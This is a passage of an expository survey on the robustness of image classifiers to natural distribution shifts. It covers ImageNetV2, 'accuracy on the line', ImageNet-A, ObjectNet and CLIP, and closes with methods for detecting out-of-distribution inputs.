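| Model A | 80% | 75% | 68.6% | +6.4 points |
| Model B | 90% | 76% | 79.7% | −3.7 points |

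A high value is not enough to make a method useful, since a method could lower both accuracies and still leave the model above the curve. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method produces. A useful method should improve both measures.

"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Most conditions were synthetic, meaning that a program had altered existing pictures, for example with corruptions or small-perturbation attacks. Seven were natural shifts, which use only unaltered pictures, including photographs of household objects, frames from videos, and ImageNetV2. People had reviewed the labels, and in a separate study people were about as accurate on ImageNetV2 as on the original test set. A classifier that recognised objects as reliably as people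 do should therefore have lost little or no accuracy on ImageNetV2.

Robustness to synthetic changes poorly predicted robustness to natural ones. The correlation between effective robustness on image corruptions and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, and for small-perturbation attacks it was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, were better predictors than the average, but training on them did not make models noticeably more robust to natural shifts.

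Adversarial training did help on one kind of test. Taori and colleagues took frames from videos and counted a model as wrong if it misclassified any of the very similar frames nearby. On one collection of these frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But adversarial training reduced accuracy so much that relative robustness for ResNet-50 was −8.5 points, meaning the ordinary network would have given a user more correct answers.

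Results were better on ImageNet-R, the collection of paintings, toys and other renditions. Training with both DeepAugment and AugMix gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points, in line with the earlier results on changes of style.

Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception to the generally poor results. The gains on ImageNetV2 were small: a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several models trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5. On ImageNet-R, the best model trained on extra data reached 29.1 points. Dataset size alone did not explain the gains, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.2 on ImageNetV2. Models trained on smaller parts of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second of the pictures, were less accurate but stayed on the same line, so adding more pictures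 of the same kind apparently does not improve effective robustness.

Later evidence also points to variety in the training pictures. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that when CLIP, a model that learns from captioned web pictures, is trained only on photographs or only on renditions, it is about as weak on unfamiliar styles as ImageNet models are.

The linear trend did not hold on every test set. It bent sharply on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

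### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how widely such lines occur. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern networks, and compared each model's accuracy on data from its training source with its accuracy on data from a different source. The $R^2$ values below are the share of the variation in accuracy on the different source that a straight line on the probit scale accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit.

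| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 0.995 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with added fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Satellite images from 2016 to 2018 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, with pretraining on ImageNet | Cameras at new locations | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, without pretraining | Cameras at new locations | 0.536 |
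| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 pictures with added Gaussian noise | 0.44 |

Where the line fit well, changing the size of the network, the length of training or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but not off it. Pretraining on ImageNet also left models on the line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images. On the wildlife camera images, pretrained models followed a different line, perhaps because ImageNet contains a wider range of camera angles.

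Miller and colleagues proved that a line must appear in a simplified setting. There are two classes, and the inputs in each form a round, bell-shaped cloud. The shift multiplies the distance between the centres by $\alpha$ and the spread of each cloud by $\gamma$, and also moves the centres in a random direction. If the inputs have many dimensions, any linear classifier that was trained without knowledge of the shift will approximately satisfy

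$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}})$$

For example, let $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, so that the classes move closer together. A classifier with 84.1% accuracy has a probit score of 1, which falls to 0.7, or 75.8% accuracy. One with 97.7% accuracy has a score of 2, which falls to 1.4, or 91.9% accuracy. Both lose accuracy, but they stay in the same order.

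The proof depends on the direction being random, because a random direction in a space with many dimensions will almost certainly have little to do with the features the classifier relies on. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, the relationship can break down completely. This may help explain why models with the same ordinary accuracy can differ so much under small-perturbation attacks.

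The theory also assumes that the shift does not change the shape of the clouds. Miller and colleagues tested this assumption using Gaussian noise, which ordinarily affects all directions equally, while natural pictures vary far more in some directions than in others. When they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 pictures, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

### Where the line fails

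The most worrying exception in the 2021 study was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, where the task is to tell whether an image contains tumour tissue. Among models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals they were trained on, accuracy on a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%, so the standard test could not be used to predict which models would fail.

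Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took networks already trained on Camelyon17 and retrained only the last layer, for one to ten passes through the training data. In nearly all cases, the versions that did better on the familiar hospitals did worse on the new one. The researchers also found inverse relationships to some degree in four of five other datasets.

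A shortcut can produce this pattern if it suggests the wrong label in the new data, for example if cows now stand on sand and camels on grass. A model that relies more on the background then does better on the familiar data and worse on the new data.

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed such cases because of the models they chose. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all the networks together, the inverse pattern vanished from their own results. Developers commonly pick the model with the best ordinary test accuracy, which in these cases means rejecting the models that would do best on new data.

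Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant input features, can also make the relationship negative.

Many benchmarks show a clean rising line, which is odd if shortcuts are common. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the benchmarks are flawed. They derive the conditions under which a shift would expose a model's reliance on a shortcut, and show that a strong rising line should not appear when those conditions hold. Most benchmarks do show one, so they are unsuitable for testing methods designed to remove shortcuts. In an updated abstract for ICLR 2026, they recommend looking for data in which an outside event, such as a pandemic, has changed the usual associations.

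A rising line can also result from averaging. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained hundreds or thousands of models for each benchmark and recorded which new examples each model got right. They then used a search program to look for the largest group of examples on which models with higher ordinary accuracy tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

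| Benchmark | New examples | Largest group with an inverse relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 |
| Wildlife cameras at another location | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Sketches, after training on other styles | 3,929 | 250 |

Across all the X-rays, the correlation was strongly positive, at 0.86, even though the inverse group makes up about three quarters of them. For example, if a better model loses 2 points of accuracy on that group and gains 20 on the rest, its average still rises by 3.5 points.

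A program searching through so many examples might find such a group by chance, so the researchers used one set of models to find the groups and another to test them. The groups were also not just the hardest examples, on which a model's ordinary accuracy had almost no relationship with its success. For the X-rays, the models that were better overall did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura (the lining around the lungs) and on those with an enlarged central chest area.

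Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, put the result more strongly in MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, saying that the best model on average could be the worst for 6 to 75% of the new data. The correlations show a tendency across many models, but they don't establish that the best model becomes the worst. They are still reason enough for a hospital to compare models on separate groups of its own patients, even when the model with the best published accuracy also has the best average accuracy at that hospital.

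## ImageNet-A and ObjectNet: unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong

Recht and colleagues had tried to match their new photographs to the old ones, while two other teams wanted photographs that ImageNet lacked. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched the web for pictures that a particular network got wrong. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, had people take new pictures under randomly chosen conditions. Accuracy fell sharply on both test sets, but for partly different reasons.

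### Filtering the web with ResNet-50

A natural adversarial example is an unaltered real photograph selected because classifiers get it wrong. Nobody designs the picture to mislead, so only the selection is adversarial. The dragonfly class illustrates how Hendrycks and colleagues built their collection, ImageNet-A:

1. They downloaded 81,413 dragonfly pictures from iNaturalist, a website where people share and label photographs of wildlife.
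2. They ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each picture. If either version recognised the dragonfly in any crop, or gave the right answer a probability above 15%, they discarded the picture. This left 8,925.
3. Some mistakes were far more common than others, so they kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion. This left 1,452.
4. They chose 80 by hand, keeping clear pictures that showed only one of the classes. With more time, they could have chosen hundreds more.

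The full set has 7,500 pictures in 200 ImageNet classes, some of them from Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. The researchers picked classes for which a mistake would be glaring. Confusing a Persian cat with a candle, for example, is less forgivable than confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier.

Ordinary classifiers correctly label about 90% or more of the usual ImageNet pictures of these classes. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scored 2.2% on ImageNet-A, where guessing would give 0.5%. The researchers estimated that their graduate students would score about 90%, but students had memorised the classes to build the set, so this figure is high for people in general.

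After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues described several kinds of failure. Networks applied some labels too broadly, using "tricycle" for bicycles and even circles, and "digital clock" for keyboards and calculators. They relied too heavily on colour and texture. They also mistook common surroundings for the object itself, predicting "nail" from wood, "shovel" from snow and "hummingbird" from a feeder. Their predictions jumped between unrelated classes in successive frames of a swimming alligator, and they labelled other pictures of the animal "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

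### What a filtered score measures

A score of 2% does not mean that DenseNet-121 would fail on 98% of the photographs on the web. The researchers kept about one dragonfly picture in a thousand, and only from those that ResNet-50 had failed on. If network $A$ does the filtering, the score of another network $B$ is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{filtered}}(B) = \mathbb{P}(B \text{ is right} \mid A \text{ is wrong})$$

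Suppose two networks, $A$ and $B$, each classify 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and a researcher keeps only the 100 that $A$ got wrong. $A$ now scores 0%. $B$ scores 0% if it makes the same mistakes as $A$, 40% if it shares 60 of them, and 90% if its mistakes are unrelated to $A$'s. The filtered test can therefore make $B$ look far better than $A$, even though the two are equally accurate on the full set.

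Taori and colleagues saw the effect of this selection when they compared 204 models. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet did little better than guessing on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2, which Recht and colleagues built without filtering by a model's errors, an extra point on ImageNet came with only about 1.1.

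They concluded that adversarial filtering does not necessarily produce a harder test, since it may select pictures that are hard only for existing models. Something similar happened in language research with Swag, a filtered test of common sense. When researchers released it, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

ImageNet-A exaggerates how often networks fail, but the networks of the time evidently shared many weaknesses. DenseNet-121 has a different design from ResNet-50, and it would have scored far above 2% if its mistakes had been unrelated to ResNet-50's.

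It is less clear whether the filter favours networks unlike ResNet-50. DeiT-small, a vision transformer, which doesn't use ResNet's convolutions, scored 19.1%. But Res2Net-50, a modified ResNet-50, scored 14.6%, so a fairly similar network could also do much better than ResNet-50. DeiT-small was also trained with Mixup, which alone raised ResNet-50's score by about four points.

### ObjectNet: controlling the photograph

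Barbu and colleagues borrowed the idea of a control from experimental science. In web photographs, chairs usually stand upright in a living room, and a network can exploit those regularities. If people photograph chairs in random positions and places, the regularities largely disappear.

The ObjectNet researchers paid workers on Mechanical Turk to take the photographs at home. A phone app specified an object, a room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations. It showed the rotation by turning a box with labelled faces. It almost never showed a picture of the object, because a picture might have influenced which mug, for example, a worker chose. The researchers checked 95,824 photographs from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000. Many of the rejected photographs were of a screen, taken by workers who did not own the object.

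ObjectNet covers 313 kinds of household object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes. On those 113, six networks from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet (2018) scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet pictures of the same classes. ResNet-152 got 29% of these ObjectNet pictures right. Newer networks did better on both sets, but the gap remained. When seven people were asked which objects were in each picture, they were right about 95% of the time.

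In Taori and colleagues' comparison, ObjectNet accuracy rose roughly linearly with ImageNet accuracy, with no bend at ResNet-50. One would expect this because nobody had filtered ObjectNet's images by a model's mistakes.

Barbu and colleagues tested what made the pictures hard by ranking the conditions from best to worst for each class, then averaging over the classes. The gap in ResNet-152's accuracy between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for camera angles. They concluded that the controls explained most of the drop.

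The ranking overstates these effects. Each class has about 160 photographs, or only about 40 per room. Even if a network's true accuracy were 29% in every room, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 15 points between the best and worst of the four rooms. The controls very probably matter, but these figures cannot show how much.

A retraining experiment is better evidence that the difficulty goes beyond an unfamiliar style of photograph. The researchers retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of ObjectNet's pictures, which the dataset's licence forbids anyone else to do. Training on eight pictures per class raised accuracy on the shared classes from 29% to 39%, and training on 64 per class raised it to 50%. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per class had typically raised accuracy by about 37 points.

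### Cropping, clutter and wrong labels

ImageNet pictures usually show one object close up, while a photograph of a kitchen counter may show many. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, argued that some of the drop came from this mismatch, and drew boxes around the objects in all 18,574 pictures of the shared classes. Networks given only the contents of the box scored 10 to 15 points above the published figures, and 20 to 30 points above the results of Borji's own program on whole pictures. Accuracy on bananas rose from 27% to 70%.

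The two estimates differ because Borji's program scored lower on whole pictures than Barbu and colleagues had, perhaps because it did not average over altered copies of each picture. Even adding 30 points to the published results would leave a gap of at least 15 points to ImageNet. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), a project that pretrained networks on large labelled collections, also reports higher accuracy with Borji's boxes and finds much the same trend across its models with and without cropping.

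In *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), a longer version of the analysis, Borji also reports that some labels are wrong and that some classes, such as bath towels and dishrags, are easy to confuse. People can identify one pet food container only by reading the packet. Borji gives examples but no error rate, so the effect on the scores is unknown. The 95% score for people may also overstate their advantage over classifiers, because naming the objects in a scene is a different task from choosing the one label that the researchers had in mind.

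In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) made a similar case about ImageNet-A. Its objects are often small and in cluttered or unusual surroundings, such as a stingray on a beach. Ten volunteers cropped the pictures by hand and removed 127 that they could not recognise or that showed several classes. One removed picture was labelled "ambulance" but contained no ambulance.

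| Network | Whole picture | Cropped to the object |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp (extra training on attacked images) | 44.7% | 59.6% |

Cropping removes the background, but it also enlarges the object. When the researchers kept each object at roughly its original size, ResNet-50 scored 16.9%, so they attributed about two thirds of its gain to the missing background. But part of ResNet-50's gain must come from the selection, because the filter had removed every picture it recognised, and any change to the remaining pictures could only raise its score. EfficientNet-B7 played no part in the filtering, so its gain of 11 points is a fairer indication.

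A person who draws a box around an object also gives the network the object's location. Li and colleagues therefore tried a program that proposes likely objects and classifies each one without human hints. This raised the score of the best network in the table from 44.7% to 54.0%.

They then removed the pictures with very small objects and those that ResNet-50 recognised after cropping, and trimmed the background of the remaining 3,286. Two trained volunteers scored 79.5% and 76.7% on a sample of 600, while the best network scored 49.6% on the whole set. Background therefore explains part of the difficulty, but networks still had trouble with the objects themselves. The pictures that people got wrong also tended to be harder for the networks.

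### How the scores rose

Hendrycks and colleagues revised their paper in 2021 with results for newer networks. Methods that had worked well on ImageNet-C achieved little here.

| Network or training method | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, retrained from scratch | 2.2% |
| with adversarial training | 1.7% |
| with Stylized ImageNet | 2.3% |
| with AugMix | 3.8% |
| with CutMix, which pastes part of one picture into another | 7.3% |
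| with pretraining on about ten times as many labelled pictures | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base, a larger vision transformer | 28.2% |

Training on ImageNet-A itself did not help either. After further training on 80% of the pictures, ResNet-50 classified less than 2% of the rest correctly. The set is so varied that learning to classify some of the pictures apparently does little to help with the others.

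Hendrycks and colleagues saw better network designs as the most promising route to higher accuracy, but combining bigger networks with far more data brought much larger gains. By 2020 EfficientNet-L2, trained partly on labels that another network had assigned to 300 million extra pictures, had reached 83.7% accuracy on ImageNet-A, according to figures cited by Li and colleagues and Taori and colleagues. That is close to the 90% estimated for people, so ImageNet-A has little room left to distinguish between stronger models. A new test of the same kind would need to filter its photographs with a newer network.

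### Learning from captions

CLIP made large gains on natural shifts without training on ImageNet's labels. To train it, Radford and colleagues collected 400 million pairs of images and text from the web, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They searched for 500,000 words and phrases and took up to 20,000 pairs for each, to cover as many visual concepts as possible.

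CLIP has two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and the similarity $s_{ij}$ measures how closely the list for picture $i$ points in the same direction as the list for text $j$. During training, the system receives 32,768 pairs at a time and has to work out which text belongs to which picture. It converts similarities into probabilities with

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{\alpha s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\alpha s_{ik}}}$$

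where $\alpha$ is a multiplier learned in training, with a maximum of 100. Training raises the probability of the correct text for each picture, and of the correct picture for each text. This is contrastive learning, because the model learns from the contrast between the matching pairs and more than a billion wrong pairings in each batch.

To classify a picture with CLIP, a user supplies the names of the possible classes as texts and picks the one most similar to the picture. If a picture has a similarity of 0.30 with "dog", 0.25 with "cat" and 0.20 with "truck", then "dog" gets a probability of 99.3% with $\alpha = 100$. Researchers call this method zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the dataset it classifies.

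Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP was much more robust than ImageNet models with the same ordinary accuracy, and that it reduced the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. The CLIP models lost about 6 points on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lost about 12. Years of work on training methods had produced no comparable improvement on ObjectNet or ImageNetV2. Effective robustness is the accuracy on shifted data beyond what ordinary test accuracy predicts. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) later tested seven natural shifts and reported that CLIP had the best effective robustness on all of them.

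### Data, language or scale

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) considered five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, the kinds of images, the use of language in training, the use of language when classifying, and the contrastive method.

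They could rule out the number of training images as the explanation because, in earlier results, models trained on random subsets of ImageNet had stayed on the same line when accuracy on shifted data was plotted against ordinary accuracy.

To test the role of language, the researchers needed the same pictures with both labels and captions. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet training pictures whose Flickr pages they could still trace. For 94% of these pictures, the text included the name of the class. The researchers trained one network on the captions with CLIP's method and another on the ordinary labels.

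With the same training pictures, captions gave the networks no special robustness, and the caption-trained networks stayed roughly on the trend line for ordinary ImageNet models. One of them scored 31.5% on ImageNet, 9.1% on ObjectNet and 3.0% on ImageNet-A.

Fang and colleagues also tested the reverse case, training a classifier on 15 million captioned Flickr pictures with almost no use of language. They first trained a network on the pictures alone. Then they searched the captions for class names, used any matches as labels, and discarded the rest of the text. The resulting classifier was about as accurate as a CLIP model trained on the same collection. In further experiments, the contrastive method and the wording used to name the classes had little effect.

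"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" attributed almost all of CLIP's robustness to its mix of training pictures. Language helped indirectly, because captions let developers use a huge variety of pictures without paying people to label them.

The evidence against captions as a direct cause is strong at the scale tested, but a model with 31.5% accuracy is much less accurate than CLIP, and language could still matter more in much larger models. The conclusion also doesn't identify which training pictures make the difference. CLIP loses its advantage on unfamiliar styles when it trains only on photographs or only on renditions, which suggests that the training data must include images similar to those in the test.

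*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports the main result. It again found no effective robustness in CLIP models trained on the ImageNet captions, which typically lost more than half their accuracy on shifted pictures. It also found that further training on ImageNet made robust CLIP models less robust, though they remained clearly more robust than models trained only on ImageNet. A developer who adapts CLIP to a narrow task may therefore gain accuracy on familiar pictures but lose some robustness to shifted ones.

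The advantage does not extend to every kind of change, since *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* found CLIP no more robust than comparable ImageNet models on ImageNet-C.

High scores on ImageNet-A are also hard to interpret when a model was trained on extra pictures from the web. Li and colleagues warn that these pictures may come from the same sources as the test photographs, and may even include some of them. Workers took new photographs for ObjectNet, but these have been public since 2019 and could now be in training data too. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this and put a one-pixel red border around every picture so that developers can search their training data for copies.

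## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Every picture in ImageNet-A belongs to a class that the tested classifiers were trained to recognize. In ordinary use, classifiers also receive many inputs that belong to none of their training classes, such as a photo of a coyote given to a classifier trained only on African species. Out-of-distribution detection scores each input and flags it for a person to check if the score passes a threshold.

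### Confidence as a warning signal

The simplest score comes from the classifier itself. Its last layer produces a number for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest lead in one logit becomes a high probability. With ten classes, a logit that exceeds each of the others by 3 gives a probability of 69%, and a lead of 5 gives 94%. A network can therefore be very confident about a meaningless input. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, and the classifier's average confidence was 91%.

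This seems to rule out confidence as a warning signal, but the network was usually even more confident about real digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline detector:

$$s(x) = \max_c\, p_c(x)$$

Inputs with a low $s(x)$ may be unlike the training data. The method needs no extra training, and it works even if the probabilities are poorly calibrated, because only their order matters.

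Suppose a classifier has confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.85 and 0.60 on five familiar pictures, and 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.40 on four unfamiliar ones. Pairing each familiar picture with each unfamiliar one gives 20 pairs. The unfamiliar picture has the lower confidence in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 16/20 = 80%.

AUROC covers all thresholds, but a user has to choose one. To catch three of the four unfamiliar pictures, the detector must flag every picture that scores 0.75 or below. That includes one familiar picture, so the false-alarm rate is 20%. Catching all four requires a threshold of 0.95, which raises the false-alarm rate to 60%. Researchers often report the false-alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs.

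The baseline's results depended heavily on how different the unfamiliar inputs were.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Average confidence on them | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 95% |
| CIFAR-100 | Photographs of scenes | 56% | 91% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 91% | 90% |
| Handwritten digits | Letters in printed typefaces | 92% | 85% |
| Newswire text | Tweets | 81% | 80% |
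| Newswire text | Weblogs | 93% | 61% |

In the last two rows, the network labelled each word with its part of speech. The detector did little better than guessing on weblogs, which are closer in style to newswire than tweets are.

The same score also separated right answers from wrong ones on familiar data, with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on digits. This is useful if a person will check every doubtful case, but a low score does not distinguish unfamiliar inputs from hard ones.

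### Outlier Exposure

An ordinary classifier learns nothing during training about what to do with pictures outside its classes. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added such pictures to the training data. Their method minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[-\ln p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{outlier}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\ln p_c(x')\Big]$$

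where $K$ is the number of classes. The first term is the usual penalty for giving the right label a low probability. The second applies to the unrelated pictures $x'$, and it is smallest when all $K$ probabilities are equal. With ten classes, equal probabilities give a penalty of 2.30. If the network gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%, the penalty is 4.15. For image classifiers the researchers set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.5.

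Equal probabilities are a sensible target because none of the labels is right for an unrelated picture. They also give the lowest possible maximum softmax probability, so the detector can stay the same. The researchers hoped that a network trained this way would become less confident about other unfamiliar pictures, and they tested it on kinds of pictures that were not in the outlier collection.

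For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the outliers were other pictures from Tiny Images, the collection from which both datasets were drawn. For Tiny ImageNet (200 ImageNet classes at 64 by 64 pixels) and Places365 (photographs of scenes), the outliers came from the full set of about 22,000 ImageNet categories, excluding the 1,000 normally used. The table gives averages over several kinds of unfamiliar input.

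| Training data | False alarms at 95% detection, baseline | With Outlier Exposure | AUROC, baseline | With Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

Even a 9.5% false-alarm rate can make most flags wrong if unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 pictures are unfamiliar. A detector with this rate catches 95 of them but also flags about 940 familiar pictures, so only about one flag in 11 is correct. With the baseline, about one flag in 37 would be correct.

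The outliers had to be varied. Making them by adding noise to the training pictures did not work, because the network learned to recognise the noise and got no better at detecting anything else. Artificial pictures from an image generator helped much less than real ones. A CIFAR-10 network improved when the number of outlier classes rose from 10 to 30, but hardly at all beyond 50. But the outliers did not have to resemble the test anomalies. Training a house-number network with natural scenes as outliers made it better at detecting emojis.

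According to the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, the method's developers could not get it to work on images as large as ImageNet's usual 224 by 224 pixels.

### Why estimating density failed

Modeling the data directly seems more principled. A generative model learns a probability density $p(x)$ over whole pictures, which should be high for pictures like the training data and low for others. Researchers proposed flagging low-density inputs as early as 1994.

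Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this with Glow, a model that can compute the density of a picture exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. The average was 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 pictures and 2.39 for photographs of house numbers. Over the 3,072 values in each picture, the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits, and each bit is a factor of two in density. A detector based on density would therefore treat the house numbers as more normal than new pictures from CIFAR-10.

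The same result appeared with two other types of generative model and with several other pairs of datasets. Averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

A one-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose the training data follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model has learned it perfectly, so that

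$$\ln p(x) = \text{constant} - \frac{x^2}{2}$$

The average of $x^2$ on the training data is 1, so their average log density is the constant minus 0.5. Unfamiliar data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 have a higher average log density, the constant minus 0.125, because they tend to lie closer to the centre of the curve, where density is greatest.

Nalisnick and colleagues derived a general version of this argument. If the two datasets have the same mean, the difference in average log density is approximately

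$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big\{\nabla^2 \ln p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_{\text{new}} - \Sigma_{\text{train}})\big\}$$

where $x_0$ is the mean, $\nabla^2 \ln p$ is the curvature of the log density and each $\Sigma$ describes how widely a dataset varies. For a simplified version of Glow the curvature is negative, as in the bell curve, so data that vary less get a higher density. House numbers have nearly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less. As the formula predicts, fading pictures towards grey raised their density, and pictures of a single constant colour had the highest density of all.

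Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found the same problem in another generative model. When it used density to tell house numbers from CIFAR-10 pictures, its AUROC was 15.8%, far worse than guessing. Outlier Exposure raised this to 75.8%, but the false-alarm rate at 95% detection was still 86.9%. The failure applies to raw density, and Nalisnick and colleagues note that other scores from generative models can work. But *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports that such methods had still not proved practical on ImageNet and were generally less competitive than scores from classifiers.

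### Anomalies that were too easy

Researchers usually tested these detectors by training a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and using other datasets, such as images of house numbers or scenes, as the anomalies. Ahmed and Courville (2019) objected in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that a detector can pass such a test by responding to differences in colour, texture or image processing.

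They demonstrated this with a model that used only individual pixel values and no information about objects. They measured average precision, the share of flagged pictures that are truly unfamiliar, averaged over thresholds. On four of five standard tests for CIFAR-10, the pixel model scored between 96.8% and 99.8%, about as well as recent published methods. On the fifth, which used patches of scenes with little variation, it scored 58.1%. Measuring how many edges a picture contained gave about 87.5% on that test.

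Ahmed and Courville argued that a detector should look for changes in meaning, and that the task determines which changes count. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a program that classifies rooms, but a program that recognises beds should ignore the kitchen. Neither program should flag a change of camera. They recommended leaving one class out of training and using it as the anomaly, then repeating this for every class. The familiar and unfamiliar pictures then come from the same source.

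On this test the pixel model's average precision fell to 11.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. The maximum softmax probability averaged 34.9%, ranging from 14.1% when automobiles were the missing class to 49.1% for deer. Automobiles look much like trucks, which were in the training data. Adding a second training task, recognising how far a picture had been rotated, raised the average to 40.2%.

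The argument is convincing for discovering new species or diseases. It is less complete for safety, because a classifier can also fail on a known object in thick fog. A flag would be useful there too if the fog makes the answer unreliable.

### ImageNet-O

The researchers who made ImageNet-A also built ImageNet-O, a harder test of detection. They started with pictures from the larger ImageNet collection whose classes are not among the usual 1,000. Pictures of the usual classes were collected the same way, so differences in style should be of little help in detection. The researchers kept pictures that a ResNet-50 had assigned to one of the 1,000 classes with high confidence, then chose 2,000 clear ones by hand. One shows a Tyrannosaurus, which resembles a triceratops, one of the usual classes.

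Hendrycks and colleagues measured the area under the precision-recall curve. Using the maximum softmax probability, ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, below the 16.7% expected from guessing. Larger networks did slightly better, with 18.0% for ResNet-152 and 24.8% for DeiT-base. Three other detection methods did not substantially improve the results.

These scores understate how well confidence detects unseen classes in general, for the same reason that ImageNet-A overstates how often classifiers fail. The researchers had discarded the unfamiliar pictures on which ResNet-50 had low confidence, which are the ones the baseline would have caught. The results for other networks are more informative because they show that different networks are often overconfident about the same pictures.

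### When detection can be learned

The difficulty is partly mathematical. Let $\alpha$ be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. A detector's overall error rate is

$$(1-\alpha)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate} \;+\; \alpha\cdot\text{miss rate}$$

Ordinary training data contain information only about a detector's false-alarm rate, not about how many anomalies it misses. A detector that accepts every input looks perfect on these data because it raises no false alarms, even though it misses every anomaly. A larger training set does not solve this without further assumptions.

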